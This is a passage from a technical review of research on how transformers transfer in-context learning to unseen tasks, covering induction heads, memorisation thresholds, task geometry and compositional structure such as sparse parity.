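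Todd and colleagues used patching, in which they took each attention head's output from a prompt where the model could copy the answer and inserted that output into the model's run on a prompt where it could not. One head raised the probability of the copied answer by 0.91 on average, while no other head raised it by more than 0.08. This is strong evidence that this head causes copying.

The copying head explains only part of how the model handles a new group, because the model also answered queries whose products did not appear in the prompt, even with the two elements reversed. Two simple rules could account for about two-thirds of these queries. One is to recognise the element that leaves others unchanged, and the other is to eliminate answers that the prompt rules out.

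### A proof that training builds reusable features

*How Do Nonlinear Transformers Learn and Generalize in In-Context Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proved that gradient descent can build features that carry over to new tasks. The proof is for a one-layer transformer with softmax attention and a nonlinear feed-forward part. An earlier workshop version, *Transformers as Multi-Task Feature Selectors*, described the same basic mechanism, in which the network attends to relevant examples and then reads their labels.

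Each input combines a relevant pattern with a weaker irrelevant one:

x = μⱼ + κνₖ

The vectors μⱼ and νₖ all have the same length and are at right angles to one another, and κ is a random number between −½ and ½. In each task, one relevant pattern has the label +1 and another has −1. Inputs with any other relevant pattern get random labels. Six relevant patterns therefore give 6 × 5 = 30 tasks.

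The theorem requires the training tasks to label every relevant pattern +1 as often as −1, so the network can't succeed by attaching a fixed label to each pattern. Six of the 30 tasks are enough to meet this requirement. The first labels pattern 1 as +1 and pattern 2 as −1, the second labels pattern 2 as +1 and pattern 3 as −1, and so on until the sixth, which labels pattern 6 as +1 and pattern 1 as −1.

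The proof tracks how training changes each part of the network. At the start, attention slightly favours examples that resemble the query, because the researchers set the initial weights that way. Training then amplifies the relevant pattern in the query and in each example. With M relevant patterns, the amplified component grows to at least about √(log M), while the components along other patterns stay much smaller.

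An example's attention score is the product of its representation and the query's. If the two share a relevant pattern, the score is of order log M, and the exponential in the softmax turns this into a power of M. Nearly all the attention therefore goes to examples that share the query's pattern, and their labels dominate the information that reaches the feed-forward part.

The important neurons in the feed-forward network learn to respond to the average of all the relevant patterns and to one of the two labels. They process the label the same way whichever pattern the query contains. A new task only changes how familiar patterns and labels are paired, so the same circuit solves it. With enough neurons, training data and examples in the prompt, the error can be made as small as desired.

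Li and colleagues also proved that the network can handle some patterns that are absent from training. A new relevant pattern must be a weighted sum of the old ones, with weights that add up to at least 1:

μ′ = Σᵢ kᵢμᵢ, where Σᵢ kᵢ ≥ 1

The new patterns must also have the same length as the old ones and be at right angles to each other. The new irrelevant patterns must be weighted sums of the old irrelevant ones. For example, (μ₁ + μ₂)/√2 qualifies because its weights add up to about 1.41. The pattern (μ₁ − μ₂)/√2 has the same length and combines the same two patterns, but the theorem does not cover it because its weights add up to zero.

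The sum seems to matter because of how the feed-forward neurons respond to patterns. Their response depends on the pattern's component along the average of the training patterns, and this component is proportional to Σᵢ kᵢ. A pattern whose weights add up to at least 1 therefore produces at least as strong a response as a training pattern. In experiments on a three-layer version of GPT-2, the error stayed below 1% when the sum was at least 1 and rose when it was smaller.

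In this small model, the evidence that the features cause the transfer is unusually direct. The researchers proved that the features built during training lead to correct answers on new tasks. They also proved that removing some of the feed-forward neurons whose weights grew large raises the error at least in proportion to the fraction removed, while removing those with small weights makes little difference. In an experiment, removing the roughly 15% of neurons with small weights did no harm, but the error grew as the researchers removed neurons with larger weights.

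The theorem doesn't explain why a network would learn a general method when memorising fits the training data better, which is the finite-pool puzzle. In the theorem's setting, memorising the pairs of patterns would bring little advantage, because with a long enough prompt, looking up an example with the query's pattern gives the right label on training tasks as well as new ones.

### Two circuits for Markov chains

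Markov chains allow a closer look at that conflict. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy trained two-layer transformers on a fixed set of ten-state chains. Each chain's table of transition probabilities defines a task. The transformer reads a sequence of up to 256 states and predicts what follows.

Throughout training, the researchers compared the network with the four candidate predictors described earlier. At first, the network predicted from how often each state had appeared in the prompt, which works only moderately well on any chain. With fewer than about 94 training chains, it then began to recognise those chains from these frequencies, and later from the transitions between states. With more chains, it jumped suddenly to estimating transition probabilities from the prompt, which works well on new chains too. With an intermediate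 number of chains, it later lost this ability and memorised the training chains.

The general method uses a circuit called a statistical induction head, which also occurs in large language models. In the first layer, each position attends to the previous state and stores a copy of it. The second layer finds the positions whose stored state matches the current one and averages the states at those positions. For example, in the sequence A B A C A B A, the current state is A, and the earlier As were followed by B, C and B, so the circuit gives B twice the weight of C.

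The memorising method uses a different circuit, which Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head. The first layer again collects pairs of neighbouring states, but its feed-forward part converts each pair into a code. The second layer's attention averages these codes over the whole prompt to produce a task vector, which identifies the chain. The final feed-forward part combines this vector with the current state to retrieve the stored probabilities. The code has to be nonlinear, because averaging separate linear codes for the two states would lose information about which states occurred together.

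### Why the general circuit appears suddenly

The first layer of an induction head stores the previous state, and the second layer looks for matches to what was stored. Neither layer is useful without the other, which raises the question of how gradual training produces both.

Gibson and colleagues answered it with a smaller network and a symmetry in the data. With unlimited chains, the ten states are interchangeable on average, so training doesn't push the network to treat any of them differently, and large blocks of weights reduce to single numbers. Two of these numbers control the jump. δ measures how strongly the first layer favors the previous state, and β measures how strongly the second layer favors matching positions.

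Both start at zero. In a rough calculation, the loss depends at first only on their product, so there is no slope to follow at the starting point. The product also gives no reason to prefer making both numbers positive over making both negative. A more careful calculation finds two small slopes:

dβ/dt ≈ I·H_N / (3N)

dδ/dt ≈ F₁ / (3N)

Here t is training time, N is the length of the sequence and H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, which grows roughly as log N. F₁ measures how much more likely than chance a chain is to return to the state it was in two steps earlier. Averaged over these chains, F₁ is about 0.08, so attending to the previous state is slightly useful. The constant I is positive because the current state tends to be slightly over-represented in the sequence up to any point where one of its common successors appears.

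These correlations are largely unrelated to the final method, but they push β and δ in the right direction. Once both are large enough, the softmax concentrates attention sharply and the loss drops. The theory predicts that the wait before the drop grows as N/log N, so doubling the sequence from 512 to 1,024 states should make the wait about 1.8 times as long. The wait grew at this rate in the reduced network and in a simplified transformer trained with plain gradient descent on sequences of fixed length.

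The researchers also tested the proposed cause by redrawing the second-to-last state of each sequence at random, which removes the correlation behind F₁. As predicted, δ then grew with the square of time instead of in proportion to time.

The waiting-time rule failed under the optimiser and position encoding used in the main experiments. The theory therefore gives a tested explanation of how the circuit can form, but does not accurately predict when it forms in the original transformers. It also assumes unlimited chains, so it leaves out the competition with memorisation.

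### Interfering with the circuits

Gibson and colleagues studied that competition by changing how fast each method develops. In one experiment, they cut the learning rate for attention to the previous state to a tenth, without changing what the network could compute. This roughly doubled the number of training chains needed for the general method to appear. In another, they made memorising easier by giving the network the identity of each training chain, and the number needed rose about tenfold. Near the original threshold of 94 chains, runs that differed only in their starting weights either learned the general method early or did not learn it during the experiment.

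These results support Nguyen and Reddy's idea that the method that develops first slows the other down. They are better causal evidence than a comparison between finished networks, because the researchers changed how one method developed and saw the outcome shift.

The general method may last indefinitely if the number of chains exceeds a much higher threshold. The time before memorisation took over grew so steeply with the number of chains that Gibson and colleagues estimate it would become infinite at about 7,000 chains. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains that the network memorised, gives about 5,000. These estimates favour Raventós and colleagues' view that some pools are too large to memorise over Wurgaft and colleagues' view that memorising them only takes longer. But both estimates are extrapolations, and the limit probably depends on network size. In a reduced model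 of the memorising circuit, removing one layer from the part that retrieves the probabilities lowered the limit about tenfold.

The team also tested the finished circuits by replacing the signal on each connection in the network with its average and keeping only the connections where this changed the predictions most. The resulting small circuits retained much of the full network's performance, and removing any of their connections made them worse. Networks that had memorised 64 or 128 chains were an exception and needed many more connections. In a patching experiment, the researchers replaced the task vector for one chain with the vector for another, and the network then predicted the next state using the second chain's probabilities. This shows that the task vector controls which memorised chain the network uses, but it doesn't test transfer to new chains.

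A further experiment tested whether transfer depends on the induction head. The researchers forced the second layer to attend equally to every position, so it could not selectively attend to matches. Networks still learned to predict new chains if their vectors had at least about 100 numbers, enough to hold the frequencies of all 10 × 10 possible transitions. These networks carried out the general method using the encode-and-average design of the memorising circuit. The ablations are good evidence that the induction head produces the transfer in the original networks, but other networks can learn to transfer without one.

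## The task-geometry account

Different networks can solve new tasks with different circuits, so some researchers study where a new task lies relative to the training tasks instead of studying the network's internals. A linear task is a point in d-dimensional space, and the training tasks form a cloud of points. According to the task-geometry account, the shape of this cloud determines which unseen tasks a transformer can solve.

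The simplest version uses distance alone. A theorem in *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) bounds a predictor's error on new tasks by its error on the training distribution plus a term proportional to the Wasserstein distance between the training and test task distributions. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance the training tasks would have to move to become the test tasks. The bound shows that small shifts add little error, but it doesn't predict when a model will succeed on more distant tasks. For example, if the training tasks cover the unit sphere in ten dimensions, their average distance from any single test task is about 1.4, yet a transformer trained on them can solve that task. The account therefore needs to specify which kinds of distance matter.

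### One training task per dimension

In *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025) calculated how many training tasks a single layer of linear attention needs. The layer trains on a fixed set of prompts, whose tasks come from a finite pool drawn from a Gaussian distribution. To keep the problem equally hard as the dimension d grows, the number of examples per prompt must grow in proportion to d, because a task has d unknown numbers. The number of training tasks must also grow in proportion to d, or the model can't learn how tasks vary in every direction. The number of training prompts must grow in proportion to d², because the layer has about d² weights.

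Lu and colleagues measured generalisation by the gap between the error on new tasks and the error on training tasks. For ridge regression the gap is zero. For the memorising predictor it closes extremely slowly as the pool grows. For linear attention, it falls sharply once the number of tasks T passes d. With long prompts, many training prompts and no noise, the formula becomes

gap = 1 − T/d if T is less than d, and 0 if T is greater than d

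in units where always answering zero gives an error of 1. The formula has a simple geometric meaning. T random tasks span a T-dimensional slice of the space, and on average a new random task has a share T/d of its squared length inside that slice. The rest lies in directions that the model never learned to use. With ten training tasks in 20 dimensions, the model misses half of a typical new task.

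Raventós and colleagues also found a threshold that grew in proportion to the dimension, but theirs was roughly 2,000 tasks per dimension instead of one. The two thresholds aren't comparable, because theirs concerns memorising the pool of tasks, which a linear-attention layer can't do. The theory explains why covering every direction takes a number of tasks proportional to d, but not why a transformer that could memorise its pool fails to do so.

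Lu and colleagues also trained transformers with two blocks of softmax attention and feed-forward layers, in 20, 40 and 80 dimensions. When they plotted the gap against T/d, the three curves nearly coincided, and the gap approached zero slightly before T/d reached one. A small gap doesn't show that a model predicts well, because the model could do equally badly on old and new tasks. In separate experiments with unlimited tasks, adding training prompts first raised the error on new prompts and then lowered it. The error peaked when the network could only just fit all its training prompts, and the number of prompts at the peak grew roughly as d². Lu and colleagues don't expect this peak when a model sees each training example only once, as large language models mostly do.

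### Directions that the training tasks favour

In these experiments the tasks varied equally in every direction. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, allowed them to vary more in some directions than in others, and to do so differently in training and at test time. A covariance matrix describes each distribution by recording how much the tasks vary in each direction and how their entries vary together. The team derived the error of a linear-attention layer for any pair of covariances, C_train and C_test:

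error = scalar part + misalignment part

misalignment part = (1/d) · trace(C_test K)

The scalar part depends on how much the test tasks vary in total, and the directions in which they vary affect only the misalignment part. The matrix K has the same axes as C_train, but it is large where the training tasks vary little and small where they vary a lot. If C_test has these axes too, the misalignment part is the test variance in each direction times a penalty, averaged over directions. The penalty also depends on the noise, the prompt length, and the numbers of training tasks and training prompts.

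A rougher measure uses one divided by the training variance as the penalty. Suppose the tasks have two dimensions, with training variances of 1.8 and 0.2. If the test tasks have the same variances, the measure is (1.8/1.8 + 0.2/0.2)/2 = 1. If all the test variance lies along the strong direction, it falls to (2/1.8)/2 = 0.56, and if it all lies along the weak direction, it rises to (2/0.2)/2 = 5. The full theory gives the same ordering. If there are enough training prompts, the test tasks with the lowest error all lie along the strongest training direction. The model does better on them than on new tasks drawn from its training distribution.

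To test whether the formula applies to real transformers, Letey and colleagues trained a two-layer network with softmax attention and feed-forward parts on 20-dimensional tasks, then varied the test distribution. The misalignment part of the formula had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the network's error across the test distributions. The rough measure reached 0.96, so most of the predictive power comes from the basic idea that test tasks should vary where the training tasks varied. CKA, a standard measure of similarity between representations, reached only 0.39. All the test distributions shared the training distribution's axes, so this comparison didn't test what happens when the axes rotate.

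### Why more training tasks can raise the error

Under this theory, enlarging the pool of training tasks can make a model worse at new ones. Letey and colleagues used 120-dimensional tasks whose variance decreased evenly from the strongest direction to the weakest, and prompts with 240 examples. The error fell as the pool grew when the test tasks came from the training distribution, but when the test tasks lay along a single weak direction, it could fall and then rise, or rise throughout.

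The reason is easiest to see if the number of training prompts is unlimited. For a direction in which the training tasks have variance c, the layer's estimate recovers on average a fraction of about

c / (c + s), where s = (noise variance + sum of the task variances) / N

of the new task. N is the number of examples, and the inputs have variance one. In these experiments s is about 0.5, so with a large pool the layer recovers about 80% of a task along the strongest direction and only 3% along the weakest. Each direction the layer uses also adds some error, because a finite prompt measures it imprecisely. A larger pool leads the layer to use more directions. If a test task lies along a direction that the layer still almost ignores, the other directions add error without helping.

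The best training distribution may therefore differ from the test distribution. Letey and colleagues calculated that when the pool is small, the error can be markedly lower if the training tasks concentrate on fewer directions than the test tasks do, because learning a few important directions well can be better than learning all of them badly. The advantage shrinks as the pool grows, and too much concentration leaves the model unprepared for the variety of test tasks.

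### Inside and outside the span

These differences disappear in long prompts. As N grows, s approaches zero, and the recovered fraction approaches one in every direction where the training tasks vary at all. In directions where they don't vary, the fraction stays at zero. Full recovery in the limit therefore depends only on whether the new task lies in the span of the training tasks, meaning the set of all their weighted sums.

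Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, proved that linear attention can learn a task that has zero probability under its training distribution. Each of their training tasks comes from one of two subspaces at right angles to each other. In three dimensions, for example, every training task might lie on the first axis or on the second, and the new task (0.71, 0.71, 0) lies halfway between them. With a long prompt, a Bayesian predictor restricted to the two axes would answer with a task on one axis or a blend of the two, which leaves a squared error of at least 0.25. Linear attention solves the new task completely because training turns its weight matrix into a projection onto the plane that contains both axes, and the new task lies in that plane.

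The theorem holds for any angle between the two subspaces and extends to more than two subspaces. It also gives a sufficient prompt length. With two five-dimensional subspaces and no noise, about 100 examples guarantee an error less than a tenth of the error from always answering zero.

The paper contrasts this with training on a single Gaussian confined to one r-dimensional subspace. If the test subspace is tilted away from it by an angle θ, the error with unlimited examples is

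error = r · sin²θ + noise variance

The layer projects the task onto the wrong subspace, and a longer prompt can't restore what the projection removes. At 30° the layer loses a quarter of the task, and at 90° it loses all of it.

Kwon and colleagues conclude that a union of subspaces allows transfer and a single Gaussian doesn't. But the two training sets differ in their span, since two five-dimensional subspaces span ten dimensions and the Gaussian covers only five. A linear-attention layer's training loss depends on the tasks only through their second moments, which are the averages of the products of pairs of their entries. A single Gaussian spread evenly over all ten dimensions, with the same second moments as the union, would therefore produce the same layer. The theorem depends on the span of the training tasks, and a union is one way to enlarge it.

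The group's follow-up paper, *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, supports this reading. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) proved that a model trained on a union also fails outside the union's span. The error follows the same formula, with r replaced by the dimension of that span.

Small GPT-2 models showed the same pattern in 20 dimensions. When they were trained on two five-dimensional subspaces, their error on tasks between the two went nearly to zero at every angle. On tasks that tilted out of the span, it settled close to the value the formula predicts. The success inside the span is more surprising for GPT-2 than for linear attention, because GPT-2 could in principle identify which subspace a prompt comes from and search only there. That Bayesian solution would fail on the tasks in between. Without noise, though, it is better than fitting all ten dimensions of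 the span only while the prompt has fewer than ten examples, and these prompts had 150. As with the wide caps, the general method therefore adds very little error.

A Bayesian predictor whose prior is confined to the span would also fail outside it, so this failure doesn't favour the geometric account over the Bayesian one. Experiments with one small model can't establish that the failure is a fundamental limitation of in-context learning, as Kwon and colleagues call it. The training tasks had almost no variance outside the span, and natural data would rarely have so little variance in any direction. With a little variance in every direction, the fraction c/(c + s) applies, and the model needs longer prompts instead of failing outright.

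Both papers also tested GPT-2 on curves. During training, each prompt used a multiple of cos(πx), cos(2πx) or cos(3πx), never a sum of them. The model predicted mixtures of all three with negligible error, while a model trained only on multiples of cos(πx) got worse as the other two components grew. Three polynomials gave the same result. So the span can consist of functions instead of coefficient vectors, although the comparison again changes the number of task types and the size of the span together.

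The 2026 paper also reports that training can be faster when two training subspaces overlap. The shared directions appear in both kinds of task and have twice the variance of the others, so the model learns them first and then learns the rest quickly. For a linear-attention layer that starts with very small weights, this shortens the long initial plateau in the loss by up to 17%, compared with training on a single Gaussian over the same span. The reduction is largest when about 17% of the directions overlap. The derivation assumes a particular relationship between the fast and slow directions, but simulations matched it, and a GPT-2 model trained on sparse and ordinary linear functions also learned the shared part first. Without overlap, training is no faster, but the trained layer still transfers to the whole span.

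### Families with few dimensions

Span is a natural measure for linear tasks, but many families of functions are curved and fill only a small part of their span. In *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners*, Shi, Lai and colleagues (2026) measure the size of such a family by its covering number, the smallest number of balls of radius r needed to cover every task in it. If this number grows like (1/r) to the power d_f as r shrinks, the family has dimension d_f. Halving the radius multiplies the number of balls by about four in a two-dimensional family and by about two million in a 21-dimensional one.

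The centres of the balls serve as anchor functions. Shi and colleagues construct a transformer that compares the examples in the prompt with every anchor and predicts a weighted average of the anchors' answers to the query. The ideal weight of an anchor h for a task f is proportional to

exp( −M · (distance between f and h)² )

where M is a constant that grows as the balls shrink. The network stores each anchor's values only at certain points, so it uses a second softmax to estimate the value at the query from nearby points. Three blocks are enough for the whole procedure.

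This is almost the memorising predictor, but its list contains anchors instead of training tasks. Every task in the family is close to an anchor by definition, whereas a finite pool of training tasks leaves gaps. A method that looks up stored tasks can therefore generalise if its list covers the family, but the list is short enough to be practical only when the family has few dimensions.

If a transformer of this type fits its training prompts as well as possible, its expected squared error on new tasks is, apart from logarithms and constants, at most the larger of

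N^(−1/3) and (N²/P)^(2/(q+2)), where q = d_f + 3d_x/α

Here N is the number of examples per prompt, P is the number of training prompts, each with its own task, and d_x is the dimension of the inputs. α describes how smooth the functions are, and it is 1 if their slopes are bounded. The first term doesn't depend on any dimension, so once training has covered the family, the prompt's examples are needed only to identify the task. When a method learns each function separately, its error usually shrinks like N^(−2α/(2α+d_x)). The new rate is better only if d_x is greater than 4α.

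Nearly all the difficulty is in training. With two-dimensional tasks, five-dimensional inputs and α = 1, q is 17, so halving the second term takes more than 700 times as many training prompts. The theorem gives only an upper bound, so real networks may need far fewer. It also assumes that training finds the best fit, which nobody has proved for gradient descent in this setting.

Shi and colleagues illustrate the benefit with quadratic polynomials in five variables, which have 21 coefficients. They trained one transformer on the full family and another on a two-dimensional part of it, without specifying that part to the model. They tested both on new tasks from the two-dimensional part and compared them with a ridge regression that fits all 21 coefficients to each prompt. The table gives the mean squared errors.

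| Examples in the prompt | Trained on the full family | Trained on the hidden part | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.078 | 0.677 |
| 8 | 0.500 | 0.031 | 0.478 |
| 16 | 0.355 | 0.017 | 0.165 |
| 20 | 0.267 | 0.016 | 0.038 |

With four examples, the specialised transformer's error was less than an eighth of the general one's. Ridge regression needed 20 examples to do better than the specialised model had done with four. This agrees with the finding of Letey and colleagues that concentrated training can help, but it is more about how many examples a model needs than about which tasks it can learn. The test tasks came from the specialised model's own training distribution, so they were unseen only in that the model hadn't trained on those particular tasks. With 20 examples, the general transformer was also far worse than ridge regression, so it evidently hadn't learned to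 make full use of its prompts. That may explain part of the gap between the two transformers.

### A test on the spherical cap

None of these papers derives its theory's prediction for the experiment in which Goddard and colleagues trained transformers on part of a sphere. The calculation is short, and the account predicts the results poorly.

The span of the training tasks doesn't by itself determine whether a model transfers to every direction. Even a tiny cap contains d linearly independent directions, so every cap spans the whole space. If only the span mattered, a 15° cap would be enough for full transfer with long prompts, but the models needed a cap of about 120°.

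Using second moments to predict the threshold gives a different wrong answer. Second moments contain only products of two entries of a task vector, so they don't change when every entry changes sign. Changing the sign of every task turns one hemisphere into the other, so both hemispheres have the same second moments as the full sphere. A layer of linear attention with a single weight matrix would therefore learn the same weights from a hemisphere as from the full sphere, which would put the threshold at or below 90°.

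The wider caps make this problem worse. In ten dimensions, the tasks' mean squared component along the cap's central axis is 0.100 for both a hemisphere and the full sphere, but 0.083 for a 120° cap. By this measure the hemisphere is more like the sphere than the 120° cap is, yet the models transferred fully from the 120° cap and not from the hemisphere.

The real transformers trained on narrow caps failed near the pole opposite the cap's centre. Linear attention does not reproduce this either. Its estimate changes sign when the task does, so it is equally accurate at the centre and at the opposite pole, however narrow the cap. For a 15° cap in ten dimensions and 50 noise-free examples, the best single layer has a squared error of about 0.05 at both points, and its largest error, about 0.62, is for tasks at right angles to the centre. A deep network with softmax can treat a task and its reverse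 differently, which the linear theory leaves out.

Anchor functions don't help either. If the anchors come from the cap, any weighted average of them has the same limits as a Bayesian predictor restricted to the cap.

The span still seems necessary, since the GPT-2 models lost whatever part of a task lay outside it. The cap shows that the span isn't sufficient, at least for the amounts of training in these experiments.

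### What the threshold might depend on

The hemisphere and full-sphere distributions have the same second moments and the same higher even-order moments, because flipping a vector's sign doesn't change the product of an even number of its entries. They differ only in odd-order statistics, such as the mean and skewness. If training on the hemisphere produces a different model from training on the full sphere, the difference must come from these statistics in some way.

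This fits the other experiments fairly well. Lu, Letey, Kwon and their colleagues all drew tasks from distributions that are symmetric about zero, so the odd-order statistics are zero apart from chance variation in finite pools. The GPT-2 models could solve tasks between two subspaces even though the training data included none from that region. A cap is lopsided, but as it widens from 90° to 120° in ten dimensions, the length of the mean task falls from 0.26 to 0.04. However, Goddard and colleagues found about the same threshold in three dimensions, where the mean still has a length of 0.25 at 120°, so the size of the mean can't be the whole explanation.

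Distance gives a threshold of 120° in any dimension. With a narrower cap, every training task is further from the opposite pole than the zero vector is, so always answering zero would do better there than answering with any training task. The match with the observed threshold could easily be a coincidence. The researchers varied the cap in steps of 15°, so the true threshold is uncertain by about that much, and nobody has shown that training responds to this distance.

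Neither idea explains why noise in the answers moved the threshold to about 135°. With noise, knowing that tasks come from the cap continues to improve predictions at longer prompt lengths, which strengthens the training incentive to preserve that knowledge. The threshold may therefore depend on how much the knowledge improves predictions, as well as on the shape of the cap. The misalignment measure of Letey and colleagues includes noise and prompt length, but it assumes tasks centred on zero. The obvious next step would be to extend it to lopsided distributions and nonlinear networks.

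The relevant geometry may also lie inside the network. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers on artificial sequences and examined their middle layers. The networks represented familiar tasks as weighted averages of learned task vectors, and tasks from outside the training distribution in separate directions nearly at right angles to those vectors. If the same happens with the cap, transfer depends on whether training develops this second way of representing tasks, and the distance to the nearest training task matters only indirectly.

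Training on tasks from a belt around the sphere, within 15° of the equator, could help separate the effect of distance from that of lopsidedness. Each pole would be 75° from the nearest training task, the same distance as between a 105° cap and the opposite pole, but the belt is symmetric. If transformers trained on the belt solved tasks at the poles, distance couldn't explain why they fail with the 105° cap, and lopsidedness would become the most likely explanation. A failure would be harder to interpret, because in ten dimensions the belt's tasks have only about a fifth of the sphere's variance along the line between the poles.

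## The composition account

The composition account treats a task as a sequence of steps, whereas the distance and span accounts treat it as a single point. An unseen task can then be a new combination of steps that the model learned in training. For example, a model that has learned to translate from English to French and from French to German has learned the steps needed to translate from English to German, even if those steps never appeared together in training. The examples in the prompt show which of the learned steps the new task uses.

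The arithmetic tasks of He and colleagues had some of this structure, since each task paired one value of a with one value of b. *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023) reported that transformers trained on very few combinations of functions could apply exponentially many others, and that they did better when they wrote out intermediate results.

### Tasks made of steps

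Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, gave the idea an exact form. In their family, a task turns an input x into T outputs, one after another. The rule for each step is one of D options, and it can use the input and all the earlier outputs:

yₜ ~ P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θₜ), for t = 1, …, T

Here θₜ is the option for step t, and the list (θ₁, …, θ_T) defines the task. Each of the T steps has D options, so the family has Dᵀ tasks. With 15 options per step, there are 3,375 tasks for three steps and about 171 million for seven.

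The main example is sparse parity. The input is a string of d bits, and each task is defined by a secret set of k positions. The answer is the parity of the bits at those positions, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. To write this out in steps, the model gives the parity of the first secret bit, then of the first two, and so on. If the input is 10110 and the secret positions are 1, 3 and 4, all three secret bits are 1, so the steps are 1, 0, 1. Each step combines the previous result with one more bit, and the only choice is that bit's position. So there are d options at each step (D = d) and k steps (T = k). If the model has to answer at once, there is only one step, and every set of k positions is a separate option.

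### How many training tasks are enough

Abedsoltan and colleagues proved that about

D ln(100DT)

randomly drawn training tasks are enough for some learner to identify every step of an unseen task with a probability of at least 98%. The prompt must also contain enough examples. For n training tasks the requirement is 2 ln(100Tn)/c², where c measures how clearly the examples distinguish two options for the same step. For parity, c is ½, because the bits at two different positions differ half the time.

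The first part of the proof shows that the training tasks probably include every option at every step. A random task misses a given option at a given step with probability 1 − 1/D, so n tasks all miss it with probability (1 − 1/D)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−n/D). There are DT pairs of option and step, so the probability that training misses at least one is less than DT·e^(−n/D). Setting this bound to 0.01 gives the formula.

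In the second part, the learner uses the prompt to identify the new task. For each step in order, it compares the options it knows with the examples and keeps the one that fits best. It therefore chooses among D options T times instead of searching through all Dᵀ tasks. The probability of a mistake falls exponentially with the number of examples.

With 15 options at each of three steps (D = 15, T = 3), the formula gives 15 × ln 4,500, or about 126 training tasks out of 3,375 possible tasks. For seven steps it gives only 139. Most of these tasks are needed because a random sample can miss some options, whereas 15 well-chosen tasks could include every option at every step. The prompt would need about 84 examples.

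The theorem proves only that a suitable learner exists, assuming unlimited examples of each training task. It isn't about transformers or gradient descent. The learner in the proof also avoids the finite-pool puzzle because it is built to treat tasks as combinations of separately chosen steps and to consider all the combinations. A predictor that memorised 126 training tasks would give the other 3,249 a probability of zero. The theorem gives no reason why a trained network would consider all the combinations, as the proof's learner does.

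### Parity without written steps

Parity is a demanding test, because transformers had already failed at it. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (*Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, 2023) trained transformers on several families of functions that map a string of bits to 0 or 1. The transformers reached 100% accuracy on rules such as "bit 2 is 1 and bit 6 is 0". On parities of two secret bits out of ten, they reached only 53.7% after 139 examples, where guessing gives about 50%. An ordinary feed-forward network trained by gradient descent on the same number of examples reached 100%, so the prompts contained enough information to learn the parities.

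There are only 45 such parities, and Bhattamishra and colleagues drew from all of them in training, so their transformers had failed to learn the training tasks, although Abedsoltan and colleagues describe this as a failure on held-out tasks. When Abedsoltan and colleagues repeated the experiment with some tasks held out, accuracy on those stayed only slightly above chance, however many tasks they trained on. Their transformers also struggled on the training tasks as the number of tasks grew.

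The transformers failed on tasks they had trained on, which weakens the explanation that the theory suggests. With one step and 45 options, the theorem requires about 380 random draws, enough to include practically every task, so it doesn't guarantee transfer to unseen tasks. A lack of transfer wouldn't explain failures on the training tasks.

A likelier reason is that a partial solution to parity doesn't improve a model's predictions, so training has nothing to build on. Each bit, secret or not, agrees with the answer half the time, so a model that has found one of two secret positions still does no better than guessing. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that the gradients fell almost to zero early in training, though they leave the exact cause open. Transformers did learn sparse parities when every prompt began with a few examples chosen to identify the function.

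### Parity with written steps

When the model writes out the steps, each secret position becomes much easier to find. The result flips from one step to the next exactly when the bit at the new secret position is 1, so the model only has to find the input position whose bits match the flips.

Abedsoltan and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer on prompts of 40 examples with all the steps written out. With 15-bit inputs, training on about 122 tasks gave more than 95% accuracy on unseen tasks, and the number of training tasks needed hardly changed as they went from three secret positions to seven. With seven positions, those 122 were fewer than 2% of the 6,435 possible tasks. They measured accuracy on up to 200 of the others, chosen at random. The number of training tasks needed also grew roughly as d ln d, where d is the input length, which is consistent with the theorem.

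These tasks fit the theorem less closely than they appear to, because each is a set of different positions in a fixed order. This restriction leaves 6,435 possible tasks instead of 171 million. It also means that a random sample of tasks doesn't cover every step evenly, although the theorem assumes even coverage.

The general method loses very little accuracy here, as with the wide spherical caps. Each example rules out about half of the wrong positions at each step, so with three secret positions, ten examples nearly always leave a single candidate for each. A predictor that had memorised the training tasks would do better only on the first few examples of a prompt.

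The prompts with steps also contain more information, since each example shows three to seven results instead of one. This kind of transfer requires examples that show the steps of the new task as well as its answers. The steps may matter most as a training signal. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), transformers that never wrote out steps still learned parity in 15 of 18 runs when training supplied the running results as extra targets. Those transformers didn't have to infer a hidden task from examples, so it isn't certain that the same method would work in context.

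To test whether the transformer identifies each step, Abedsoltan and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the secret position from the last attention layer as the model wrote each result. With three secret positions, the classifier was right 91% to 100% of the time on tasks it wasn't trained on. The model therefore represents the correct position when it writes each result. The researchers didn't test whether altering this representation would change the answer.

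### Arithmetic and translation

In the arithmetic test, the model combines a string of bits from left to right, using either + or × at each step. With two options per step, 25 steps give more than 33 million possible tasks. Training on a few hundred of them was enough for transfer, and the number needed grew with the number of steps, T, about as slowly as D ln(DT), where D is the number of options per step. The theorem's figure for 25 steps is only 17 tasks, so the formula predicted how the number would grow much better than it predicted the number itself.

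In the translation test, a word is translated through a chain of languages, for example from "butterfly" to "papillon" to "schmetterling" and back to "papillon". With four languages and ten translations there are about a million chains, and again a few hundred were enough. The test is easier than it may seem from the number of chains, because the prompts label each word with its language, so the model can read off the steps instead of inferring them. The final word also depends only on the first word and the last language.

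In the translation test, the number of training tasks needed grew in proportion to T, faster than the theorem suggests. Abedsoltan and colleagues think this may be because errors accumulate. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, all the steps in a ten-step chain are right about 90% of the time. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) proved that the error on an unseen chain is at most the sum of the errors on its steps, multiplied by a factor that doesn't depend on the number of steps. They also constructed a case in which the error grows in proportion to that sum. So a model may need to perform each step more accurately as chains get longer, even if it has learned every option.

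### Which combinations training can leave out

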